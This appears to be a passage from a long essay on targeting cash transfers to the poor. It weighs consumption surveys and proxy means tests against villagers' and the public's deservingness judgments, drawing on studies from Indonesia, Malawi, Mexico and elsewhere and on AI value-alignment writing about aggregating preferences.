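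Much of the research on deservingness comes from rich countries and concerns unemployment benefit and similar payments. Wim van Oorschot, a social policy researcher, used a 1995 survey that asked Dutch people how far 29 groups should have a right to financial support. He proposed that people apply five criteria: control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need. Claimants seem more deserving if they are not to blame for their hardship, show gratitude, have contributed to others, resemble the person judging them, and are in greater need. Need is the only one of these that a poverty formula is meant to measure.

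Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, tested the criteria on 360 people in the United States and 400 in Germany. Each person read about eight fictional unemployed men, all aged 35 with average past earnings, and said what percentage of his former salary each man should receive. The researchers varied the other details at random. They also separated past contributions from current effort, which van Oorschot had treated as one criterion.

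| Criterion | Detail that varied | Effect on the benefit people would give |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Resigned or was laid off | About 10 points lower if he resigned |
| Effort | Job applications per week | About 10 points lower if he was not looking |
| Reciprocity | Years of social security contributions | Higher for eight years than for one |
| Identity | Country of birth | Lower for most immigrants |
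| Need | Number of dependants | Clearly higher only with a partner and three children |
| Attitude | Thankful or felt entitled | Little or none |

Fault and effort mattered most, and people hardly cared whether the man was grateful. The weak result for need is less informative, because the descriptions varied need only through the number of dependants and never mentioned hunger or debt.

A judgment of deservingness can also depend on a belief about the future. In *Welfare state deservingness in the era of mass higher education*, Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026) showed 3,916 Americans pairs of workers who had recently lost full-time jobs with the same income, and asked which of the two should get government help. A university degree lowered a worker's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, even though respondents could have blamed the less educated workers for not studying.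 The effect was larger among people who thought graduates would find new jobs more easily. Half the respondents first read that computers and the internet had improved graduates' prospects relative to other workers', and they were even less willing to help graduates. Indonesian neighbours may likewise have been thinking of future earnings when they ranked families with little schooling as poorer.

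### Quick judgments from a few words

In *Deservingness versus values in public opinion on welfare*, Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues argue that people judge deservingness automatically, as soon as they see a relevant clue. In 2006 they surveyed 2,043 Danes by telephone, telling each about one of four people on social welfare benefits. The interviewer then asked whether that person should face stricter requirements to take part in job training and similar programmes. The researchers coded the answers from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement).

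The average was 0.21 for "a young man" and 0.56 for "a woman in her fifties". Adding that the woman had a work-related injury raised her average to 0.71, and an elderly man who had worked all his life scored 0.79. A later web survey of about 500 people produced the same order with smaller differences.

People who knew little about politics relied on these clues no more than people who knew a lot. Belief in economic equality made respondents more lenient towards the young man but not towards the injured woman or the aged man. When the clue was clear, people with different politics reached much the same verdict. This agreement is consistent with an automatic response, but people might also agree because they had all thought carefully and shared a standard. *The Deservingness Heuristic and the Politics of Health Care* (Jensen and Petersen, 2017) reports more direct evidence that people tend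 to class the sick as deserving before they are conscious of making a judgment.

Petersen (2012), in *Social Welfare as Small‐Scale Help*, traces the habit of judging who deserves help to human evolution, in which people needed to regulate exchanges of help within small groups. *Who Cares If They Need Help?*, an article in *Political Psychology*, argues that how much clues about deservingness influence a person depends on how strongly that person believes in helping others in need.

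A quick judgment can still be a good one, but the Danish results show how much it depends on the description. Whoever chooses to mention an injury in a case file and leave out a criminal record has already influenced the verdict.

### Who should get a service

In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) asked how far such judgments could guide automated decisions about public services. They recruited 747 Americans online and gave each person ten choices between two fictional people. Depending on their group, respondents allocated housing, college tuition, pain relief for Covid patients or life-saving Covid treatment. The researchers randomly varied eight traits of the fictional people, including age, race, occupation, health and criminal history.

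Respondents favoured people with children and disfavoured people with a history of violent crime, whatever the service. The effect of age depended on the service. Respondents favoured people in their seventies over younger people for housing and pain relief, but favoured younger people for tuition and life-saving treatment. A designer who learned a rule about age from the housing decisions and applied it to life-saving treatment would therefore go against the respondents' own judgments.

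The answers also depended on who was asked. Democrats gave almost 10 percent more to fellow Democrats, and Republicans about 5 percent more to fellow Republicans. Democrats favoured people who had grown up poor over people who had grown up rich, while Republicans showed no significant preference. The sample leaned Democratic and was 76 percent white, so its average is weak evidence of what Americans as a whole would choose.

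Respondents mostly ignored race when the description stated it, but Hannan and colleagues warn that racial bias can enter through criminal history, because American society has long associated being Black with crime. A system that learned from these choices would count criminal records heavily and could disadvantage Black applicants without using their race. The experiment could not measure that harm because it assigned race and criminal history independently, while in real records the two are connected.

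### Chiefs, relatives and fertilizer in Malawi

All these respondents were choosing between imaginary people and had nothing to gain or lose. *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) studied village chiefs in Malawi who allocated real benefits. The chiefs usually inherit their position, and the government did not check their choices. In 2012 they decided who got vouchers for almost free fertilizer and seed, and who got food aid worth about $72 after a drought and a currency crisis. The official guidance was to help the poor, but it did not define who was poor.

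The researchers followed 1,559 households in 61 villages. They measured need by each household's spending per person on food that families usually buy rather than grow, and compared the chiefs' choices with those of a simulated proxy means test and a lottery. The results for 2012, counting households that got a share of someone else's aid, were:

| | Chiefs | Simulated formula | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
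| Farm inputs: households wrongly included | 14.4% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| Food aid: households wrongly included | 15.1% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| Farm inputs: mean squared error | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Food aid: mean squared error | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.87 |

The number of places was fixed, so each method wrongly left out as many households as it wrongly included. The chiefs' error rates were not significantly different from a lottery's. But their mistakes were much less serious than a lottery's when measured by squared error, which gives more weight to households far from the cutoff. The formula did better than the chiefs on both measures, partly because the researchers had fitted it to the same households a year earlier. When they used a formula fitted to a separate national survey, the error rates rose to 12.6 and 14.5 percent, neither significantly different from the chiefs' at the 5 percent level.

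Chiefs favoured their relatives. Among households with similar food spending and other traits, relatives were about 12 percentage points more likely to get food aid. Since 59 percent of all households got some, that means roughly 68 percent of related households and 56 percent of others. Greater knowledge of relatives' troubles does not seem to explain the gap, because aid was no more closely matched to need among relatives than among other households.

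Basurto and colleagues estimated how much this favouritism raised the average spending of the people who got food aid. They multiplied the share of households related to the chief, the relatives' proportional advantage, and the gap in spending between relatives and others:

0.27 × 0.19 × 0.053 ≈ 0.0027

The loss is less than 0.3 percent. It may be zero, because the calculation assumes that relatives are richer, while the survey found that they spent slightly less than other households. But an unrelated family that went without food because of the chief's family ties has a fair complaint, regardless of the average effect.

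The chiefs' local knowledge also helped. They gave food aid more often to households that had suffered a drought or flood, which the formula did not capture. Neighbours in Central Java lacked this kind of knowledge, although job losses are harder to see than flooded fields.

Their choices about fertilizer are more surprising. In 2014 the researchers asked roughly a third of the households how much they would harvest with and without it. On average, these households expected fertilizer to add 14.5 bags of 50 kilograms each. A household that expected twice the gain of another had received about $2.80 more in farm subsidies, which averaged $52, but practically no more food aid. The formula would, if anything, have given less to the household that expected the larger gain.

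Helping a productive farmer can also help poor neighbours if the farmer shares the harvest. More than half the households had received something from other villagers in the past 90 days. In villages with more sharing than average, doubling the expected gain widened the gap between a household's farm subsidy and its food aid by about $10. In the other villages, it had almost no effect on the gap.

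The comparison with food aid makes it unlikely that chiefs were just favouring confident or respected people, who should have received more food aid as well as more fertilizer. But it does not rule out reverse causation, since farmers who received more fertilizer in 2011 and 2012 may have learned to expect more from it by 2014. The subsidies were also not assigned at random, and the gains are the farmers' own estimates.

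If the pattern is real, an auditor who looked only at poverty would have counted some of the chiefs' most useful decisions as errors. The same chiefs also unfairly favored their relatives, so a government that trusted all their judgments would accept that favoritism, while one that rejected them all would lose the useful decisions.

### Who gets left out

The case of the Seattle dialysis committee shows that a small group of citizens can favour people of higher economic status even when lives are at stake. We can't tell from this one case how often that happens, or how many more poor patients another method would have accepted. Dialysis was scarce, so any rule would have turned some people away.

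Immigrants are a more recent example. Knotz and colleagues found that German respondents gave smaller benefits to men born in Italy, Romania or Morocco than to otherwise identical men born in Germany. All the men had the same range of contribution records, so respondents were not just assuming that immigrants had paid in less. Several governments have cut immigrants' access to benefits, and Knotz and colleagues cite the negative public image of immigrant claimants as an explanation. The experiment shows that birthplace alone can lower the support people give a claimant, but it doesn't prove that public opinion caused the cuts.

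Communities that choose recipients do not always exclude minorities. In the first Indonesian trial, ethnic minorities were more likely to get the money than other households with the same consumption. An evaluator has to make that comparison for each group, because average satisfaction can hide exclusion. Suppose 95 percent of a village rates the selection 3.3 out of 4, and a despised group that makes up the other 5 percent gives it the lowest rating, 1. The village average is still about 3.2.

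### Four reasons to discount a judgment

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that a society that respects people's preferences should not count all of them. He wanted to count the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. On his view, utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot require us to help that person hurt another. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended this kind of filtering, which he called "laundering", in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). Their work and the cases above suggest four tests.

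*Does the judgment rest on a false belief?* Neighbours may refuse to help a man because they think he is lazy when he is ill. Officials can tell them about the illness and ask again. If the neighbours change their minds, their earlier judgment did not reflect their own standards. Facts can also make people less generous. The Americans who read about graduates' prospects became less willing to help them.

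*Does it serve the judge?* Harsanyi thought a preference was moral if a person would hold it given an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. A chief who did not know which family would be his own would have no reason to favour it. The committee members in Niger who ranked their own households as needy fail the same test. But a self-interested claim can still be true, since a committee member may really be poor. It is sensible to have someone else assess that household and still use the member's views on the other households.

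*Does it express hostility to a group?* Harsanyi called such preferences antisocial, and they are the hardest to detect. People rarely say they want a family to suffer, but they may say the family is lazy or point to a criminal record. They may also feel no hostility and prefer their own group. In the experiment by Knotz and colleagues, Americans gave less to Canadians than to people born in the United States, which looks more like loyalty than hatred. But when a programme has a fixed number of places, loyalty to one group excludes another just as hostility would.

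*Could the judge defend it in public?* Goodin argued that people who have to justify a collective choice to others tend to set aside their more selfish or spiteful reasons. A resident could tell a meeting that "she raised half the children in this village", but not that "her husband once insulted me". Reminding people to be fair is probably not enough. When Hannan and colleagues asked anonymous respondents, who had no audience, which choice was "most fair" instead of whom to choose, answers changed significantly for only one of the four services.

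The public test can also mislead. The Malawian chiefs said they chose mainly by need, so they may have been unwilling to admit giving fertilizer to better farmers. Yet they could have defended that choice by pointing to the larger harvest. Residents who all despise the same family, on the other hand, can say so openly without embarrassment. The test works only if the audience includes the people who would lose and those people feel free to object, which residents at the public meetings in Niger may not have felt.

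### Whose values do the filtering?

One objection is that whoever discounts other people's judgments brings their own values back into the decision. An official who calls a preference hostile, or a reason indefensible, may simply disagree with it. The community would then control the decision only when it agreed with the official.

The Seattle committee shows how serious this objection is. A member might sincerely believe that a man with a good job contributes more to the city than a man without one, and should therefore be treated first. If the member is right about the men's jobs, gains nothing from the decision, bears the unemployed man no ill will and is happy to explain the reasoning in public, this preference passes all four tests. To reject it, a designer needs a further principle, such as that a patient's economic status should have no bearing on access to life-saving treatment. That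 principle is a moral commitment, which the designer cannot derive from any test of how people formed their opinion.

The objection does not show that officials should count everything, because giving full weight to spite is also a moral choice, and the people it harms can reasonably ask for a justification. The four tests also differ in how much they depend on the official's own values. Evidence can settle whether a man is ill or whether a household belongs to the chief's family, and most residents would probably accept that such facts matter. Whether a preference is hostile is much more open to dispute.

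Goodin's defence of laundering suggests a way to rely less on outsiders. People have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may resent a neighbour, for example, and still wish not to act on the resentment. Before any household is named, a facilitator could therefore ask residents which reasons should count, and later hold them to their answers. Residents who had agreed that family ties should not matter would have little reason to complain when the facilitator discounted a vote for a cousin. But if they had agreed to exclude every family of a despised caste, they would be applying their own standard consistently. An official who overruled them would then have to defend equal treatment as a value in its own right.

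## What should count: measured welfare, people's judgments or a fair procedure

An official can impose a value on a village by insisting on equal treatment, or by overruling the villagers because their list leaves out households below the poverty line. The value is easier to miss in the second case because the official relies on survey figures. Before anyone builds a system to choose recipients, someone has to decide its aim, which could be to raise welfare as measured by a survey, to follow the judgments of the people concerned, or to carry out whatever a fair procedure decides.

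### What a survey can do that a meeting cannot

In the first Indonesian trial, only about half the households sent anyone to the open meetings. The others depended on their neighbours to speak up for them, and a new or unpopular family may have had no one to do so. An enumerator who visits every home records the roof and possessions regardless of what the neighbours think of the family.

Consumption figures also let a government compare villages. Kanbur and Shaffer (2006), in *Epistemology, Normative Theory and Poverty Analysis*, point out that the poorest household in an affluent community might count as the best off in a poorer one. Suppose one village's three poorest households consume $3.00, $3.20 and $3.50 per person per day, and another's consume $1.20, $1.40 and $1.60. Even if both villages rank their households perfectly, a government that sees only the rankings cannot tell that the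 poorer village should get all the money. The score that Wiegand learned from villagers' rankings avoids this problem by giving each trait the same weight in every village of a region. It would mislead if owning a cow indicated wealth in one village but not another.

Outsiders can check a consumption figure, too. Kanbur and Shaffer call this property "subject-invariance", meaning that two competent people who measure the same household should get the same result. This allowed Lighthouse Reports to find the errors in Kenya's formula. Nobody can rerun a village meeting in the same way. Researchers in South Africa came close by holding each ranking exercise three times with different facilitators and averaging the results. Such a test can show that a ranking does not depend on the facilitator, but it cannot detect a prejudice that all three groups share. Alatas and colleagues note that formulas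 have a weakness too, because people have learned over time to manipulate some proxy means tests.

### Consumption was somebody's choice

Economists who measure poverty by consumption consider people poor when they cannot satisfy their basic preferences. They infer those preferences from what people buy and use spending to measure how far people have satisfied them. They usually base the poverty line on the cost of a diet with enough calories. Kanbur and Shaffer trace this approach to the philosophers David Hume and Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to base ethics on observable facts, and to the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted the same for the measurement of welfare.

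It makes sense to prefer a measure that can be observed, but being observable does not show that it captures what matters. People in a university or a statistics office made these choices without the villagers' involvement. Even officials do not always agree with them. Alatas and colleagues cite a study of a Chinese welfare programme whose administrators used a broader idea of poverty than the economists who evaluated it.

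The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that what matters is people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and to be. Two men may each consume $2 a day, but if one cannot walk and spends 50 cents getting to market, he can do less with the same money. A survey that counts his fares as consumption treats a cost of his disability as a benefit.

Kanbur and Shaffer describe a case from Guinea in which the choice of measure changed who seemed to be deprived. National survey data did not show that women were poorer than men. Households headed by women had less consumption poverty than those headed by men, even under different poverty lines and adjustments for household size. But when men and women in the village of Kamatiguia ranked people's well-being in separate groups, both groups placed all but two of the married women below every male head of household. They said that women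 worked too much and had too little say in decisions, which household consumption data do not measure.

Defenders of measured welfare can reasonably reply that consumption may be the right measure for a cash programme, even if it is a poor account of a good life, because cash can raise what a family eats but will do little about who in the family carries the water. Letting outsiders choose the measure is not always a fault either. A statistician who sets a poverty line in the capital does not know which families will fall below it, and so is less able to favour some of them.

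A government can also ask people what poverty means and then measure it the same way everywhere. In one project that Kanbur and Shaffer discuss, researchers gave food security, which had figured prominently in local rankings, a standard definition and recorded it in a census. This made the results comparable but left out the other things people had mentioned, such as overwork. If the government adds them back, someone has to decide how much weight each should have relative to food security.

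Sen also gave a reason to be wary of asking people how they are doing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, quotes his remark that someone who has known mostly misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone who grew up with more. Such people may ask for less because they have come to believe they can't hope for more, and a system that took their answers at face value would then give them less.

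Adaptation to hardship may be relevant to the widows in the first Indonesian trial, whose neighbours ranked them much poorer than they rated themselves. If the widows had got used to hardship, their neighbours' view would be nearer the truth than their own. But the gap would look the same if the neighbours simply thought widows ought to get help. Adaptation also does not always stop people from saying they are worse off. The women of Kamatiguia had presumably been overworked for years, and they still ranked women below men.

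### Neighbours as judges

People's judgments deserve weight partly because of what people know, although the Indonesian studies disagree about how much neighbours know about each other. Another argument is that people are entitled to run their own affairs, even badly, so a village that has to live with a list has some claim to draw it up.

But a villager who ranks her neighbours is helping to decide other people's incomes rather than running her own affairs. Gabriel objects more generally that people have preferences about how others behave, and that a system that automatically counted those preferences could restrict other people's freedom or happiness.

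Some arithmetic shows what can go wrong. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a theorem of Harsanyi's that researchers often use to justify adding up people's preferences. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's goal must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

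*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal. But if people's utilities include sympathy for others, equal weights can still favor popular households. In the village of six households, a dollar for the widow, D, might be worth 1 to her and 0.25 to each of four households that are fond of her, so it adds 2 to the total. A dollar for the couple, C, whom no other household is fond of, adds only 1.

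Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the theorem applies most naturally to preferences about a person's own welfare. They recommend treating people's answers as information about what matters, not as wants that a system should satisfy. A neighbour's ranking then counts as testimony, weighted by how much the neighbour knows, and the neighbour's pleasure at seeing the widow helped is no further reason to help her. This answers the objection, but it leaves the villagers' judgments with no authority of their own. An official could justifiably ignore them if a survey turned out to be a better guide to hardship.

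Someone defending the claim to authority can reply that the village decides as a body, as a town council does when it spends its budget, and that councils routinely affect other people's incomes. But we expect a council to give reasons, and a ranking contains none. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same complaint about preferences in general. A ranking records what people chose but not why, so a reasoned disagreement between two groups looks like a difference in taste.

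### Does the case against overruling villagers survive a large loss?

Alatas and colleagues defended the Indonesian lists without claiming that villagers have a right to decide. Their argument weighs a small loss of welfare against a large gain in satisfaction. Let *L* be the welfare lost by using the villagers' list, *S* the extra satisfaction, and *v* the value of a unit of satisfaction. A government should follow the villagers if

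*vS* > *L*

In the first trial, the measured loss was so small that even a low value of *v* would be enough to outweigh it. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about how large *v* is, which a government facing a larger loss would need to know. In Niger the trade-off hardly arises, because the recipients chosen by the community consumed more than those chosen by the proxy means test, and people were no more satisfied.

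Bangladesh is a harder case for relying on residents' judgments. For every 1,000 households, the formula would have reached 54 more of the poorest than the residents' ranking did, and GiveDirectly was paying about $300 to each recipient. Even if the residents had preferred their own list by as much as the Indonesians did, a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, that seems unlikely to make up for the loss to a poor family that went without. The residents' defenders also couldn't argue that the residents were using a better idea of poverty, because their public rankings matched households' ratings of themselves less well than the formula did.

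Satisfaction can matter for a more practical reason. Angry officials may refuse to hand out the money, as some did in Indonesia, and this gives a government a way to put a number on *v*. In the first trial, the villagers' list achieved 97 percent of the formula's reduction in the poverty gap. If resistance stopped 4 percent of the payments under the formula, the villagers' list would come out ahead. In Bangladesh, the residents' list would have achieved about two-thirds of the formula's gain in utility, so resistance would have had to stop about a third of the payments. (Both calculations assume that the community's list meets no resistance and that a stopped payment does no good.)

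The argument for leaving the villagers' list alone therefore holds for the Indonesian trial but not for a loss as large as the one in Bangladesh, unless villagers have a right to decide however large the loss. Anyone who believes in that right does not need the poverty figures and would also have to defend the residents' list in Bangladesh.

### What could everyone accept?

People who cannot agree on what to measure or whose opinion to follow may still agree on a fair way to decide. Kanbur and Shaffer connect village discussions of poverty with discourse ethics, a theory associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as a participant in a discussion. The discussion has to actually take place, and everyone should have the competence, opportunity and freedom to take part fully.

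No real meeting reaches that ideal, but facilitators can get closer to it. Kanbur and Shaffer mention separate discussions with marginal groups and role plays in which people swap social positions. The organizers of a survey about an anti-poverty programme in Vietnam could not script every follow-up question, so they listed probes for both good and bad effects and had interviewers use a balance of the two.

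Wiegand considers the Indonesian rankings the result of a "relatively fair and democratic discourse". This seems generous, because about half the households stayed away and the theory requires the approval of everyone affected. Wiegand himself cautions that Indonesians may be unusually willing to take part in communal projects.

The theory also has a problem, because Habermas meant it for questions of justice, not for questions about what makes a life go well. Kanbur and Shaffer drop that restriction to apply the theory to poverty. If Habermas was right to insist on the restriction, a discussion could settle who has a claim to the money but not what poverty is. *Poverty Knowledge, Coercion, and Social Rights* places the main value of discourse theory in helping people learn from one another rather than in making collective choices. On that view, a meeting could be worth holding even if it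 ended in disagreement, because the neighbours might learn, for example, that the couple are deep in debt.

Gabriel asks AI designers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true morality. He thinks reasonable people might, for example, value everyone's interests with priority for the worst-off, or hold an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds. One villager might choose C out of concern for the worst-off, while another might choose D because she has cared for the village's children.

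Such people may still share some principles for different reasons, which philosophers call an overlapping consensus. If a headman favours his cousin, some villagers might object because it is unjust, and others because their religion forbids it. They could agree on a rule against such favouritism, but the rule would not help them choose between C and D.

Gabriel also considers the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing whose place they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be either C or D would want to know how much each household's consumption varies. With the σ of 3 that Aiken and colleagues used, an extra dollar is worth 1/*c*³ to a person who consumes *c*. If C consumes a steady $1.80, the dollar is worth 0.171 to C. It is worth 0.108 to D in an ordinary month, when she consumes $2.10, and 0.579 in a bad month, when she consumes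 $1.20. On average, it is worth more to D if more than about one month in seven is bad. Part of the dispute therefore becomes a factual question about how often D has bad months, which a single interview about last month's spending could not answer.

### Negotiated standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that the people concerned have negotiated, instead of matching or adding up their preferences. The standards should suit each system's job, and its builders should be able to justify them to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. For example, villagers could agree that every household should get a hearing without agreeing on how many cents of consumption widowhood is worth.

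People may not agree, but a system could still follow the norms they would agree to if they bargained. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this idea and proposes low-effort ways to approximate the ideal agreement when time and other resources are short. That could save a great deal of negotiation. But a ministry could also claim that the villagers would have chosen its formula if they had thought about it for long enough, and nobody could disprove it.

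Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reply that people who disagree can often run separate systems, as long as these do little harm to others. For example, one village could rank households by food and another by land. C and D cannot use separate systems, because only one transfer is left and giving it to D takes it away from C.

### A floor beneath the procedure

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that people with bad values may endorse those values when they negotiate. They propose a fixed floor that no local preference can override. A system should aim at competence but may not sacrifice factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness to get better results. Above the floor, it can adapt to the values of the people it serves.

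Kazeev and Phan support this with surveys of widely held values that they think an AI system should not adopt. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. This shows that the practice is common, not that people approve of it. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, which is better evidence of their values.

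Kazeev and Phan answer critics who call the floor undemocratic by arguing that a majority can follow a proper process and still adopt a discriminatory norm. They answer those who call it Western by arguing that each part of it has a benchmark that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as the facts for accuracy and results for competence.

In a village, a system that respected the floor could not leave a man out because of a false rumour that he was lazy, help a headman sell places on the list, or mislead residents about how it chose. But the floor would not settle whether to use the formula or the villagers' ranking. Kazeev and Phan concede that anyone who judges a system by its outcomes must first choose the outcome. Their example is advice about education, which an evaluator could score by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They let the user's goal determine the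 choice and accept that, where people contest the goal itself, choosing one is "a legitimate value tradeoff". People contest the choice of consumption in the same way.

The floor may also rule out less than Kazeev and Phan suppose. They say their commitments would keep an AI system from endorsing caste segregation. But they define the rule of law as the predictable, impersonal application of rules, whatever a particular law contains. A village that openly excluded every member of a caste, and told no lies about it, could arguably stay within all the limits wherever the law allowed the exclusion. To prevent this, a designer would have to add equal treatment to the floor, and equal treatment has no external benchmark of the kind Kazeev and Phan ask for.

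### Who counts as affected

Discourse ethics and negotiated standards both depend on the agreement of the people affected, so both require deciding who those people are. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI system that works well and transparently can still be misaligned because it serves some people's goals at the expense of others'. LaCroix distinguishes shareholders, such as developers and companies, from stakeholders, whose lives the system affects. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the model.

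*The households left out* have the most to lose, especially if they are poor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, when people disagree sharply about what is harmful, designers might put all the weight on the person who objects most strongly. Applied to cash transfers, this would protect families that a majority would ignore, but it would also reward whoever complained loudest. And if there isn't enough money for every poor household, even a perfect list would leave out some with a serious objection, so a veto would block every list.

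Other villages lose nothing when one village prefers D to C, but they do lose if it gets more than its share of the places. They therefore have a claim to a common measure for dividing the budget, but not to a say in who gets that village's places.

*Taxpayers* have an interest in what the programme is for. If a parliament votes money to relieve hunger and a village uses it to reward good neighbours, taxpayers can complain even if everyone in the village is delighted. But a taxpayer in the capital does not know C or D and will not go hungry whichever of them gets the money, so it is hard to see why her opinion of them should count.

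Donors have more freedom to choose whom they help, since nobody is entitled to their gifts. GiveDirectly, for example, could decide to pay only households with thatched roofs in Kenya. But the right to choose a gift's purpose does not make a donor a good judge of who is poor, and the people a donor overlooks cannot vote the donor out.

Meetings and consumption figures can both overlook individuals within a household. Adults at a meeting speak for children who cannot attend, and consumption per person is calculated as if everyone in the household got an equal share. A married woman in Kamatiguia would be counted as receiving an equal share of her household's consumption, even if she had little say in how her husband's household spent its money.

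## Turning people's judgments into a target a machine can optimize

If villagers' idea of "poor" includes something that a consumption formula leaves out, a designer can try to infer their standard from their choices. A computer could then apply that standard to households that no meeting has ranked, as Wiegand's score did in Indonesia.

### How much is widowhood worth?

In the imaginary village of six households, the villagers gave the last transfer to the widow, D, who consumes $2.10 a day, instead of the couple, C, who consume $1.80 each. Assume that C and D differ in nothing else the villagers care about. Assume also that the villagers rank households by a score that rises as consumption falls, with a bonus *w* for widowhood:

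score = −log(consumption) + *w* (if widowed)

The villagers chose D, so her score must be at least as high as C's:

*w* − log(2.10) ≥ −log(1.80)

*w* ≥ log(2.10/1.80) ≈ 0.154

Going from $2.10 to $1.80 is a 14 percent cut, so the villagers treat widowhood as at least as serious as a 14 percent cut in consumption.

The list sets no upper limit on *w*, because the villagers would have drawn up the same list if they put every widow first, however rich she was. To find a limit, a facilitator could ask about invented households. If the villagers would choose a couple on $1.80 over a widow on $2.60, *w* is at most log(2.60/1.80), or 0.368, which corresponds to a 31 percent cut. Asking next about a widow on $2.34 would halve the remaining range, whatever the answer. Real villagers also care about household size, illness and much else, and they sometimes contradict themselves, so a computer looks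 for the weights that make all their choices together most probable.

Even an exact value for *w* would leave out something important. Whether it makes sense to pay D depends on how much she would gain from the money as well as on how much her gain counts. The villagers should choose her if

(weight on D) × (gain to D) ≥ (weight on C) × (gain to C)

If they think the money would do D twice as much good as C, they could choose her while giving her welfare only half the weight of C's. If they choose her even though they think it would do her less good, they must be giving her welfare more weight than C's. In the Kenyan programme that Haushofer and colleagues studied, households headed by widows appeared to gain less.

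### Separating who gains from who counts

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to separate the two. They begin with a randomized trial of a programme and use it to predict, from a household's traits, how much the programme would change its consumption, its children's health and their schooling. They then write the value of paying household *i* as

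*ω*ᵢ × (*β*₁ × change in log consumption + *β*₂ × change in sick days + *β*₃ × change in missed school days + *α*)

Here *ω*ᵢ is the household's welfare weight, which depends on traits such as its income and size. Each *β* is the importance of an outcome, and *α* is the value of paying a household regardless of what the money changes. A computer searches for the weights that make the programme's actual ranking of households most probable. The statistical model is the same rank-ordered logit that Wiegand fitted to villagers' rankings.

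Without a further assumption, many sets of weights would fit equally well, and an analyst could attribute the whole ranking to favouritism and none of it to the gains. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some traits, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or of men over 55, affect how much a household gains but not how much it counts. Two households might have the same income, size and schooling but a different mix of ages, so that one would gain more from the money. If the programme tends to rank that household higher, the gains themselves seem to matter.

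### What Mexico's poverty score implied

They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they kept up school attendance and visits to the doctor. The government used a proxy means test to select families. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 were randomly chosen to start in 1998, and the other 186 started in 2000.

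By late 1999 the programme had raised eligible households' consumption by about 16 percent. It had reduced sick days by 0.17 per young child and hardly changed school attendance. Indigenous households gained far more consumption than others. Björkegren and colleagues then estimated the weights implied by the poverty score's ranking of 7,767 households with children. They did the same for a revised score that the government introduced in 2003, and in 2023 they surveyed 429 Mexican residents about whom such a programme should favour. Converted into multipliers, the results are:

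| If the household... | 1999 score, ignoring gains | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| has twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| has one more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| has a head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| has a head who finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

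A multiplier of 0.84 means that a household's welfare counts for 16 percent less than that of an otherwise identical household. Once the estimates include how much families gained from the money, indigenous families appear to count for slightly less than others. The programme might look as if it favoured them, because in the 1999 ranking alone they seem to count 1.83 times as much as others. But they gained so much from the money that a planner who gave everyone equal weight would have ranked them even higher.

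It is uncertain whether indigenous families really counted for less. The multiplier rose above 1 when the researchers valued gains in pesos instead of proportionally, and also when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both cases, the ranking alone still exaggerated how much the programme favoured indigenous families. The evidence that PROGRESA did not strongly favour them is therefore better than the evidence that it discriminated against them.

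About 55 percent of the value implied by the ranking came from paying a household at all, 45 percent from the rise in consumption, and less than 1 percent from health and schooling, although policy documents had emphasized both. Families decide how to use the money, so for anything they choose, the method measures only how far the programme's priorities differ from theirs. A government that valued schooling exactly as much as parents do would get a weight of zero for it, so the low figure does not mean that officials were indifferent to children's health or schooling.

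Statisticians built the 1999 score to predict which households had low incomes per person, so the weights also don't show what officials intended. Families with an educated head may have a low weight because schooling predicts income, not because anyone thought their welfare mattered half as much. The audit shows what officials would have to defend if they had chosen the ranking deliberately.

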